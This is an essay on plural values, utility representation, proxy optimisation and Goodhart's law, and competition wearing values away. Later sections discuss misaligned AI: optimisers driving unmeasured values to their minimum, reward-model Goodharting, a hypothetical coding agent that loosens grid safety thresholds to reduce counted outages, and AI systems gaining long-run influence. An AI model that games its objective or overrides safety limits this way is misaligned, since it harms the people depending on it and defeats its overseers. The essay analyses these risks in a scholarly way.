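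On Broome's view, each sharpening (each way of making "better than" precise) ranks all the options. Completeness is therefore definitely true, although no particular ranking is definitely the right one.

A utility function u gives each option a number so that x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Of any two real numbers, one is always at least as large as the other, so a single function would rank A against B even when the values provide no ranking. Suppose an economist gives both careers a utility of 10. The improved legal career must then get more than 10, perhaps 10.1, which ranks it above music and contradicts the third premise. Giving law or music the higher number at the start contradicts the first premise.

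A set of utility functions can represent a ranking that leaves some options unranked against each other, which a single function cannot. Option x is at least as good as option y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a number. Suppose the legal career scores 8 out of 10 for security and 3 for creative fulfilment, the musical career scores 3 and 8, and the improved legal career scores 8.2 and 3. One function gives security 60 per cent of the weight and creative fulfilment 40 per cent, and the other reverses these weights. Both functions place the improved legal career above the original, but the first places both legal careers above the musical one and the second places them below it, so neither legal career is ranked against the musical one.

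| Career | Security weighted at 60% | Security weighted at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Improved law | 6.12 | 5.08 |
| Music | 5.00 | 6.00 |

Both functions rank improved law above law, so improved law is better. They disagree about whether law ranks above music, and they still disagree when improved law replaces law. Raz's example has this pattern.

The method works for any transitive relation in which each option is at least as good as itself. For each option z, define a function that gives x the number 1 if x is at least as good as z, and 0 otherwise. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so no function gives x a lower number than it gives y. Conversely, suppose no function gives x a lower number than it gives y. The function for y gives y a 1, so it must also give x a 1, which means x is at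 least as good as y.

Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals cannot represent parity. One simple interval rule gives each option a range of numbers and counts one option as better than another when its whole range is higher. This rule fails in the small improvement pattern, where A+ is slightly better than A and B+ is slightly better than B, but neither improved option is better than the other original. Under the rule, the range for A+ must lie wholly above the range for A, and the range for B+ wholly above the range for B. If the top of A's range is no higher than the top of B's, then the range for B+ also lies wholly above A's, and the rule wrongly counts B+ as better than A. If B's top is lower, the rule wrongly counts A+ as better than B.

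An institution that publishes a single index has in effect chosen one function from the set. When all the functions rank one option above another, a higher score on the index is a real improvement. When their rankings differ, the index still puts one option first, but which one depends on the weights somebody chose. For example, a career adviser who used only the first column of the table would recommend law to everyone.

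### Optimising and maximising

People still have to choose when there is no complete ranking. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards for such choices. An optimising choice must be at least as good as every alternative, while a maximising choice only has to be one that no alternative is better than.

Andersson and Herlitz illustrate the difference between optimal and maximal choices with fruit. A pear is better than an orange, while an apple is incommensurable with both. No choice is optimal, because neither the apple nor the pear is at least as good as the other. But both are maximal, because no option is better than either of them. The orange is not maximal, because the pear is better. Someone who insisted on optimising would be stuck like Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not decide what to eat.

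Chang thinks maximising is too weak a standard. She holds that a positive relation between the options has to justify a choice, and she doesn't count the fact that neither is worse as a positive relation. If the apple and the pear are on a par, she can accept either choice, but if they are truly incomparable, reason cannot justify either. This seems too strict as a rule for action, because someone who picks the apple has avoided the one clear mistake, which was to take the orange.

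### Going round in circles

Maximising causes problems when choices come in a series. Suppose a woman has a legal career, A, that pays £60,000 a year. A slightly worse legal career, A−, would pay £59,000, and a musical career, B, is incommensurable with both.

1. She has A, and somebody offers her B. B is not worse, so she may swap.
2. She now has B, and somebody offers her A−. A− is not worse than B, so she may swap again.
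3. She now has A−, and somebody offers to return A for a one-off fee of £200. A is better by £1,000 a year, so she pays.

Each step was permissible, yet she is back where she began and £200 poorer. Nothing in Sen's standard stops her from repeating the steps. Having one scale has the real advantage of consistency, so anyone who chose by a single utility function would avoid this loss. The steps would require u(A) ≤ u(B) ≤ u(A−) < u(A), which is impossible.

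Broome replied that someone who chooses one option over another has also decided against any worse version of the rejected option. Once the woman has chosen music over the better legal career, she has also chosen it over the worse one. She may later change her mind and take the worse legal career, but then she should disown her earlier choice. Broome doesn't think she is irrational if a genuine change of mind leaves her worse off, but he would find it puzzling if she endorsed both decisions at the same time.

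He has since added a reply based on vagueness. However we make "better than" precise, either A is better than B, so she was wrong to swap A for B, or B is at least as good as A and hence better than A−, so she was wrong to swap B for A−. She has therefore definitely made a mistake, even if there is no fact about which swap it was. This explains the unease about her choices as a whole without implying that either one was wrong by itself.

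Nien-hê Hsieh's reply concerns what happens after a choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, succeeding in a career may require a person to view what it offers favourably. The attractions of law may then no longer apply to the new musician as they did before. A person who changed careers every month would also fail at all of them. The reply works well for careers and marriages but badly for holidays, because Katie could swap her booking several times without becoming more attached to Florida.

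Chang distinguishes reasons that the facts give people from reasons that people create by committing themselves. When options are on a par, the given reasons do not settle the choice, and the woman can commit herself to music. She then has a new reason to stay with it, which may make the offer of A− worse. But Chang also thinks people may choose without committing, which she calls drifting, and accepts that this can leave them worse off. She regards that risk as part of being free to change direction. Broome points out that commitments do not always solve the problem, since a person's commitments can be incommensurable with other values.

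These replies are enough to protect individuals. An institution is more vulnerable, because the official who approves the second swap may not know who approved the first, or why. It could guard against the cycle, without assuming a complete ranking of the options, by keeping a record of its decisions and requiring reasons for reversing them.

### Two risky options

Incommensurability also makes risk harder to handle. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) poses a problem that Andersson and Herlitz restate with fruit and a coin toss. In their version, an apple and a pear are incommensurable, and adding ten cents to either does not make it better than the other.

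| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Apple | Pear |
| Second | Pear and ten cents | Apple and ten cents |

The second lottery looks better, because both give an even chance of each fruit and the second adds ten cents whatever happens. But however the coin lands, the second lottery does not produce a better result than the first would have. If it lands heads, the second gives a pear and ten cents, which is not better than the apple from the first. If it lands tails, the second gives an apple and ten cents, which is not better than the pear from the first.

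Hare thought people should take the extra money. Others, including Miriam Schoenfield, think it can be rational to choose either lottery. A set of utility functions supports Hare's view, provided that the functions measure strength well enough to average over chances. On each function, the first lottery's value is the average of the numbers for the apple and the pear. The second lottery's value is the average for the same fruits with ten cents added, so it is higher on every function, even if the functions rank the fruits differently. A committee that compared policies one scenario at a time could miss an improvement of this kind.

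### Friendship and money

Raz had another reason for thinking some goods were incommensurable. Most people would refuse a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month, and would feel insulted by the offer. Raz took this refusal to be part of what companionship is. He thought that only people who believe friendship and money are incomparable can have friends.

Raz had to explain why people still move far from their friends for better-paid jobs. He answered that taking cash for a friend has a symbolic meaning that taking a distant job does not. Work and friendship are both parts of a life, and people can reasonably balance them in different ways. He also refused to say that friendship is better than money, because that would mean people who give up friendship for money act against reason. He thought they just live without a certain good.

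Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, imagines a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. She agrees that a friend might have to refuse, but not that a friend must believe friendship and money are incomparable. Thinking that her friendship with Eve is worth more than one dollar hardly prevents her from being Eve's friend. Incomparability is also symmetrical, applying to money as much as to friendship, so believing the two are incomparable cannot express a special regard for friendship.

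Her third objection is that Raz's conclusion holds only relative to a social convention. Friendship and money would be incomparable for people who take part in the practice of friendship, but might be comparable for everyone else. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that nobody could correctly compare them.

Chang instead explains the refusal by saying that friendship is emphatically better than money. This accounts for the insult, since the billionaire's offer treats something precious as if it were for sale. It also fits with lonely people's willingness to give up some of their wealth for a friend, if that were possible. Her explanation is better than Raz's, and it means that refusing to sell a friend is not evidence of incomparability.

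Lives can be completely ranked by friendship and money without putting a price on friendship. Suppose that more friendship always outranks any amount of money, and that money matters only between lives with equal friendship. This ranking is complete, but if friendship and money both vary continuously, no utility function can represent it. At each level of friendship, a richer life is better than a poorer one, so each level needs its own stretch of the number line, and the stretches cannot overlap. There are uncountably many levels, but the number line has room for only countably many separate stretches, because each contains a different fraction and all fractions can be put in a list.

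Few people hold such an extreme view, and if friendship comes in a limited number of levels, a single numerical scale can represent even that view. Still, Raz was right that pricing a good can interfere with having it. For example, calculating the benefits of every conversation can make someone a poor friend.

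## How optimising an incomplete measure removes what it leaves out

An index gives no weight to the values it omits. The third premise of the argument against efficiency is that optimising a measure erodes those values, and the fourth is that gains on the measure do not make up for the losses. Simple mathematical models help show when each premise is true.

### Why omitted values fall to their minimum

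In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled an AI system that pursues an incomplete version of its designer's goals. Their model fits a hospital or a government department equally well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world, s, by L numbers, one for each attribute people care about, and make four assumptions.

1. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.
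2. Resources are scarce. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises whenever any attribute rises.
3. True value, U(s), is continuous and rises with every attribute.
4. The optimiser follows a continuous proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those.

The optimiser keeps changing the world, within feasible limits, until the proxy is as high as possible. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, if this process settles at one state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state.

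To prove this, suppose the process settled while some omitted attribute, such as personal care in a clinic, was still above its floor. The clinic could then cut care slightly without lowering the proxy, which does not include care. Because C rises with every attribute, the cut would free some resources. Spending them on a measured attribute would raise the proxy, so the proxy had not reached its highest level.

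This proof does not use true value, so the result holds whether or not plural values share a scale, and whether or not anyone minds losing the omitted attribute.

The theorem depends on the second assumption, that more of an omitted attribute always leaves less for the others, which is not always true. If patients tell a kind doctor about symptoms they would hide from a brusque one, kindness makes diagnoses more accurate, and managers who care only about accuracy have a reason to keep some of it. Omitted values can survive to the extent that they help to produce the score. The theorem also doesn't specify how quickly the end point is reached, so an organisation that optimises slowly may never come near it.

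Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy includes only the first two. The site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. True value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system diverts attention and screen space from the unmeasured attributes. True value eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

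### Twelve units of staff time

For example, a clinic divides twelve units of staff time among speed, accuracy and personal care. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of time spent on one of them adds less than the one before. The clinic's score includes only the square roots for speed and accuracy.

| Speed | Accuracy | Care | Score | True value |
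|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Splitting the twelve units equally gives the highest true value, 6. Managers who maximise the score end up with the allocation in the bottom row, which raises the score from 4 to 4.90 but lowers true value from 6 to 4.90. Most of that loss comes from giving up the last two units of care, which lowers true value by about 0.99, compared with about 0.11 for the first two.

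Optimising the score can also do some good. If the clinic starts with two units each of speed and accuracy and eight of care, true value is 5.66, and moving time out of care first raises it to 6 and then lowers it. If the clinic starts with half a unit each of speed and accuracy and eleven of care, true value is only 4.73, so even the bottom row is an improvement.

### Whether growth makes up for the loss

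Defenders of efficiency can reply that optimisation also produces more to share out. Suppose better organisation raises the total from 12 units to 20. If managers still maximise the score, the clinic has ten units of speed, ten of accuracy and no care, and its true value is 6.32. This is more than the original 6, so growth has compensated for the complete loss of care, as it would have at any total above 18. The clinic's value is still below the 7.75 that an equal split of the 20 units would have given.

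If logarithms replace the square roots, true value falls without limit as care approaches zero, because the logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero. No amount of speed and accuracy can then make up for losing care completely.

If something stops care from reaching zero, growth can compensate again, but a lower floor requires more growth. True value is a sum of logarithms, so it depends only on the product of the three numbers, which is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 at the equal split. With a floor of one unit of care, a total of 17 units restores the original true value, since 8 × 8 × 1 is also 64. With a floor of a hundredth of a unit, the clinic needs a total of about 160 units.

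Growth can fail to make up for the loss of care even when the value of care is modest. Suppose x units of an attribute contribute x/(1 + x) to the total, which approaches but never reaches 1. The equal split, with four units each, gives 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Without care, the total stays below 2 however many units the clinic has, because patients soon have nearly all the speed and accuracy they can use.

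The stronger reading of the fourth premise, that the gains do not justify the losses, therefore depends on how far one value can substitute for another, especially when one of them is scarce. Showing that values are plural does not settle this, because speed, accuracy and care are separate values in every version of the example. Berlin's weaker reading, that something is still lost, holds in all of them for anyone who counts care as a good in itself.

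Square roots and logarithms both describe diminishing returns, and few people could say which describes personal care better. If both are admissible, the larger clinic without personal care ranks above the original clinic under one function and below it under the other. The two clinics are then unranked, like Raz's two careers, so a defender of efficiency cannot claim that growth has compensated for the loss.

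### When the harm is guaranteed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value to or below any given level.

The first condition is that, for every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Strongly diminishing returns are enough for this, given some technical assumptions. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Under square roots, a floor of zero units of care is not low enough to bring the twelve-unit clinic below 4.90.

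In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if some floor is low enough, and the actual floors may not be. In his example, true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy leads to a true value of about 4.25. A world that starts with three units of each therefore loses value, but one that starts with two of each gains it, because beauty cannot fall below zero.

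Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every value function with a limit to how bad things can get. Optimising a proxy can still do harm when there is such a limit, so Neth proposes two other conditions.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has some omitted attribute above its floor. By the first theorem, maximising the proxy then never leads to the best feasible state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now.

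Actual Balance holds for the clinic that starts with an equal split of 12 units, because no clinic with 12 units and no care can beat 4.90. Once 20 units are available, Actual Balance fails, because 6.32 is better than the original 6, but Minimal Balance still holds. The two conditions therefore separate the easily supported claim that maximising a score misses the best outcome from the more contentious claim that it leaves people worse off than before.

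They also suit pluralists better than compactness does. Actual Balance needs only an ordering of states, which can be incomplete. The condition is plausible for many institutions, though someone has to check each case. For example, a university department may gain something by publishing more papers that are each a little less significant, but if none of the papers matters, it is hard to believe that publishing more of them helps.

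### Goodhart's law and the tails of the error

Some proxies omit a value, while others track the goal with some error. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest M. An option can score highly because it serves the goal well or because its error is large and positive. Which is more likely depends on how quickly extreme values of G and ξ become rare, which is described by the tails of their distributions.

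If two strangers' heights add up to four metres, both are probably tall, because nobody is three metres tall. If their combined wealth is a billion pounds, one of them is probably extremely rich and the other is not. This is because height has a light tail and wealth has a heavy one. When the errors in a measure are light-tailed, like height, an option with a very high score probably serves the goal well too. When the errors are heavy-tailed and the goal is light-tailed, the top score probably comes from one enormous error.

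In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two results for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, harder selection raises the expected goal without limit. If the error's tail is much heavier than the goal's, extreme selection is no better than no selection. They also tested two of the reward models that developers use to train chatbots on human ratings. The scores appeared to have light tails, which is some evidence that the errors did too, but they warned that future reward models might have heavier tails.

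Heavy tails can make a good proxy fail under surprisingly mild selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if a proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.9, selecting much less than the top half can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few measures of schools or hospitals are likely to reach.

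In a simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared 100,000 recommendation algorithms for a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already watched. The measure underestimated this drift. Across all the algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the algorithm that scored highest on the measure (61,099) scored only 986 on the goal. The best algorithm for the goal would have scored 56,539 on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

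Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. This assumption fails when the omitted values compete with the measured ones for the same resources. In the clinic, the score minus the true value is −√care, so the error is highest for the options with the least care. With square roots the error can never exceed zero, which limits the harm, but with logarithms it grows without limit as care approaches zero.

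Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. They studied a case in which both are normally distributed and possibly correlated, and the goal varies more than the error. Among the top options, the correlation between measure and goal shrinks towards zero, yet the goal keeps rising. They call this benign, since choosing by the measure does no harm even though it no longer distinguishes well among the best options.

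They then built a case in which large errors tend to occur when the goal's value is low. In this case, optimising the measure pushes the goal's value towards its minimum. The value fell faster when the error's tail was lighter. A lighter tail is therefore not always safer, and predicting whether a measure will fail also requires knowing what produces its errors.

### Whether value is fragile

In 2009 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is "fragile", meaning that losing even one part of it could make the future worthless. He imagined a future whose inhabitants had lost the capacity for boredom and replayed one perfect experience forever. His argument is an extreme version of the claim that one value cannot replace another.

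*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy as catastrophic if optimising it hard enough lowers people's expected value to the minimum possible. Its first theorem covers a world with finitely many outcomes, none of which people rate as perfect. In such a world, unless a test guarantees that the proxy matches people's values exactly, some catastrophic proxy can pass it.

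One example is a railway junction with two trains. People score letting both go straight at 0.9, turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which train turns, and turning both, which causes a crash, at 0. A proxy could match these scores for three of the four outcomes but give the crash 1.0, and anyone who optimised it would crash the trains.

A second theorem covers continuous worlds. Even if a test passes only proxies that are almost never wrong by more than a tiny amount, some catastrophic proxy will pass, however strict the test is. The proof constructs such a proxy from people's own values by adding a thin spike at the worst outcome. The spike is too narrow to affect the proxy's average accuracy, but a powerful enough optimiser will find it.

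But these theorems do not show that every flawed proxy is catastrophic, or even that many are. Cross and colleagues describe the proxy in their second proof as not particularly natural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. The researcher Katja Grace had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky, arguing that although leaving the nose off a face ruins it, computer systems that learn to draw faces hardly ever do so. The chance of a catastrophic proxy depends on how people or machines arrive at their proxies, which the theorems do not cover.

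In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain before a highly capable agent can pursue it safely. Specifying even one safe outcome in detail takes a great deal of information. That outcome may be unattainable, so the objective also has to identify safe alternatives, perhaps millions or billions of them. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the total is prohibitive.

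In their model, an agent that acts at random does little harm, because bringing about extreme outcomes takes competence. They imagine a capable coding agent that runs an electricity grid and aims to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. Someone who knows that people hate one blackout can infer that they would hate most others. Marklund and colleagues also consider a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the information required may still be enormous. But learning the value of one group still gives no information about the others, which is not how people usually learn what others care about.

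### Stopping before the proxy fails

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information people can supply about their preferences, there is some proxy that uses no more than that amount and improves on the starting point if it is optimised weakly enough. The theorem only requires that some of the default ways of acting sometimes turn out better than others. Similarly, the clinic that began with too much care gained from optimising its incomplete score until it reached the equal split.

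Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful, and conclude that the optimisation of general-purpose AI needs a principled limit. Their argument is strongest for irreversible harm, because when harm is reversible, people may be able to stop after they notice things getting worse.

Neth roughly recommends stopping when true value starts to fall, looking for a better proxy and beginning again. Managers then need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, which is much easier than measuring true value. The method fails if nobody notices the decline, and declines in omitted values are easy to miss because those values are often hard to observe. It also fails if stopping is not an option, as for a firm whose competitors carry on.

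Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a more ambitious method, in which people regularly identify the two attributes where a unit of resources adds the most and the least to true value. They put those two in the proxy and hold all the others constant. Under the model's assumptions, repeating this leads to the best feasible state. Neth objects that people would hardly need a proxy if they could measure every attribute and its effect on true value.

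### Measuring everything

Measuring the omitted values as well sometimes solves this problem. A clinic that can survey its patients about personal care should probably do so, and once the score includes every value, the first theorem no longer applies.

One obstacle is that some values are hard to measure at all. Using several proxies and requiring good results on each can help, but Neth points out that they may all miss the same value. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining proxies might average out some of their errors, but leave this for future research. Averaging works best when the errors differ, and a value that every proxy omits produces the same error in each.

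A measure that includes every value can still give them the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues prove that optimising a measure that rises with every attribute people care about can lead to an outcome they consider poor. The outcome will be efficient, meaning that nobody could raise one attribute without lowering another, but people may care very much which efficient outcome they get. In one example, an AI system that runs a restaurant accurately measures both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives meals too much weight, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

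How much a wrong weight matters depends on the form of the measure. Suppose the clinic's new score adds the square root of care at half its proper weight. Maximising this score gives care 1.33 units and leads to a true value of 5.77, close to the best possible 6. Now suppose the score instead adds raw units, counting each unit of speed or accuracy as 1 and each unit of care as 0.9. Maximising it gives care nothing, because a unit of care always adds less to the score than a unit of speed, however little care is left. The second score leads to a worse result even though its weight for care is more accurate. Including a value in a measure does not protect it unless the measure also reflects how much more the value matters when it is scarce.

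A minimum requirement is often more practical than a weight, particularly if there is no single correct weight to find. If the clinic must keep at least two units for care, managers who maximise the original score choose the middle row of the table and reach 5.89. They only need to check that the two units are there, and nobody has to decide how much speed a unit of care is worth. Someone still has to think of including care and set the minimum.

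### When other people's values look dangerous

A measure that includes everything one person cares about may omit something that matters to another. People who worry about AI often discuss a "paperclipper", an imaginary system that turns the world into paperclips because its goals differ from ours. In the 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that if value is fragile, so that even slight differences in values lead to worthless outcomes under extreme optimisation, then other people look like paperclippers too.

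People's values can differ greatly. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or life in an experience machine, which are among Yudkowsky's examples of futures that have lost their value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it. The same reasoning applies even to a person's future self, whose values may change a little after reading a book or falling in love.

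One reply is that people's values would converge if they thought about them for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He doesn't accept the bleak conclusion either, because he thinks a great many people would do far better with unlimited power than a paperclipper would. If he is right, either people's values are more alike than the examples suggest, or value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks.

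Carlsmith mainly suggests that the problem is as much about the balance of power as about values. People have never shared a single utility function, and they live together partly because checks and balances keep anyone from gaining complete control, so they don't have to find out what that person would do with it. He also says that a balance of power is not enough by itself, because those who care about good things need enough power to protect them. Still, his suggestion weakens the case for perfecting a measure and then optimising it without limit, because even a measure that captured one person's values exactly would be an incomplete proxy for everyone else's.

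## How competition wears values away without anyone choosing it

A balance of power leaves several parties competing, and competition can remove things that none of them wanted to lose. Suppose that every year the least profitable café in a street closes and somebody opens a copy of the most profitable one. If comfortable chairs reduce profits because customers linger over one cup, hard chairs will slowly replace them. No owner has to prefer hard chairs, or even know how chairs affect profits. The process keeps whatever earns more, so it is optimisation, although nobody directs it. If it ran to its end under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions, comfort would fall to its minimum.

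### A thousand fish farms

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) imagined a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each owned by a different company and earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste pollutes the water and costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so together the farms wipe out their profits. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, each earns $700 a month.

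One owner, Steve, then switches off his filter. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and earns $999, while everyone else earns $699. Other owners see this and copy him. When k farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − k dollars and each of the others earns 700 − k.

| Farms without a filter | Profit without a filter | Profit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
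| 300 | $700 | $400 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

Once more than 300 farms have switched off their filters, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered. But at every stage, a self-interested owner still has reason to switch off, because doing so earns the owner an extra $299. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so the lake's total profit falls by $700 with each switch and reaches zero when all 1,000 farms have switched off.

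Steve proposes a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 a month while the others earn $699, and others start turning off their filters again. A pact with a monthly fine of $300 would hold if someone could collect the fine, because it is larger than the gain from cheating.

Alexander took the name of the ancient god Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He used it for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it would rather stop, and he stressed that no such agent exists.

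Selection can favour polluters even when polluting is against their own interest. Suppose a lake has only two farms, each earning $700 with its filter running. Switching off a filter saves its owner $300, but the waste costs each farm $400. The owner's profit would fall to $600, so a self-interested owner would leave the filter on. But the neighbour's profit would fall further, to $300. If the bank lends only to the more profitable farm, the polluter is the one that expands.

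### When art and play stop paying

The fish farmers lose only money, which they were all tracking anyway. Another of Alexander's examples is closer to the pluralist's worry. The first rats on an island full of food have time to rest and make art. As their numbers grow and food runs short, rats that make art in the evenings raise fewer young than rats that forage instead, until only foragers are left.

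The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which questions the assumption that evolution tends towards more worthwhile forms of life. Humour, music, dancing and play take time and energy. One theory is that they survived because they advertise the health and intelligence of whoever can spare that time and energy. Bostrom pointed out that future agents might find ways to prove their abilities that take less of both, and then agents that only worked could displace those that also played. In a bleaker scenario, minds running on computers hand over one task after another to specialised programs, until the economy is as complex and productive as ever but has no conscious people in it.

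Bostrom argued that this could happen, not that it will. How likely it is depends on whether the losers can do anything about it.

### Races and handicaps

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith separated two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay treats as one. One is the negative-sum race, in which competition leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative would. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, and the fish farmers would all prefer clean water. Agreement may be hard to reach and enforce, but nobody opposes it in principle.

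The other problem arises when good values are themselves a competitive disadvantage. Carlsmith imagines agents, which he calls locusts, that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They therefore have no reason to sign a treaty limiting growth.

Even a small handicap compounds over time. Suppose two trading families start with equal fortunes. One reinvests everything and grows its fortune by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends part of its income on music and grows its fortune by 8 per cent. After 100 years the musical family owns about 14 per cent of their combined wealth, and after 250 years about 1 per cent. It is still not poor, since its fortune multiplies more than two thousand times in the first century. Falling behind threatens its music only if both families need something in fixed supply, such as land, or if the richer family can use force.

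The musical family could also reinvest everything now and pay for music later. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, relies on a general version of this idea. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, because an extra mark never hurts. Christiano's assumption is that a group of people can copy any strategy an AI system with the wrong values uses to gain influence over the long-run future, and gain about as much if they have similar resources. If such a system controlled 1 per cent of the world's resources and people controlled the rest, people might hope to decide how 99 per cent of the universe's resources are used. Jessica Taylor had argued for this by symmetry. If the people were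 divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI system, each group should end up with as much as the system does.

The assumption fails when copying a strategy requires one party to give up more than another. The musical family can postpone its concerts, but if its rival never stops reinvesting, the family can never safely begin them. Someone who thinks lying is wrong cannot copy a strategy of lying without giving up part of what they were competing for. The same is true of anyone who cares about suffering, if the winning strategy involves exploitation. Carlsmith adds that people who want to protect fragile human bodies are vulnerable in a way their rivals are not. He also says that an agent saves time if it never stops to ask whether its methods are cruel, even if the answer would have horrified it.

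Some moral commitments help people compete. A merchant known to be honest, for example, finds partners more easily. Carlsmith thinks the assumption that moral commitments are a competitive handicap may well be false in important ways, but nobody knows how large the handicaps are.

He also doubts that a world of locusts would be as empty as it sounds. Locusts with rivals would have to be intelligent to solve new problems and build spaceships, and any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, and gives missiles as an example of something that is not very beautiful. Instrumental reasons to cooperate with useful partners also don't protect those who are too weak to be useful.

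### How much competition there really is

In the economic model of perfect competition, many firms sell identical products, anyone can enter the market, and everyone has all the relevant information. The price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, which leaves firms no money for anything unprofitable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Alexander in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that the real world is rarely like this. Coffee growers do not keep poisoning their customers, local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and most communities get most people to contribute. Most cells never turn cancerous, although selection for rapid growth inside a body produces cancer.

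*Moloch Hasn't Won* summarises Alexander's own explanations for why so much of value survives. There may be resources to spare for a while, cruelty may be inefficient, rivals may be competing to supply nice things, or people may coordinate. Alexander expected only coordination to last as technology improved. Mowshowitz concedes that the ordinary obstacles to competition would not stop an extremely powerful optimiser, but he objects to people talking as if one were already at work.

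Several of his examples are cases of coordination, which supports Alexander's choice of remedy. Coffee, for example, is safe partly because governments ban poisons. But the examples also show that coordination is more common than the story of the lake suggests.

Other critics reply that people are not wholly selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In experiments, many people cooperate anyway, including prison inmates. In daily life, people also usually deal with the same neighbours again, which gives them another reason to behave well.

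A little kindness would not save the lake. An owner who switches off the filter gains $299 and costs the other farms $999 in total. An owner who valued a neighbour's dollar at 5 cents of their own would count that cost as about $50 and switch off the filter. To leave it running, they would need to value the neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents, and they would then earn $300 a month less than each polluter. Generous owners can bear that if a farm can survive on lower profits, so unselfishness protects values mainly where competition is already imperfect.

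### The same powers that enforce a pact

Coordination lets a group act on what its members want, which may be bad for everyone else. If a thousand fish farmers can enforce a pact to use filters, they can probably also enforce a pact to fix the price of fish. The lake would be clean, but customers would pay for both the filters and the farmers' extra profit.

The problem is larger when the competitors are states, or future agents with values like a locust's. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) introduced the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A good singleton could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable among many independent powers, but Bostrom noted that a singleton could also be bad or neutral.

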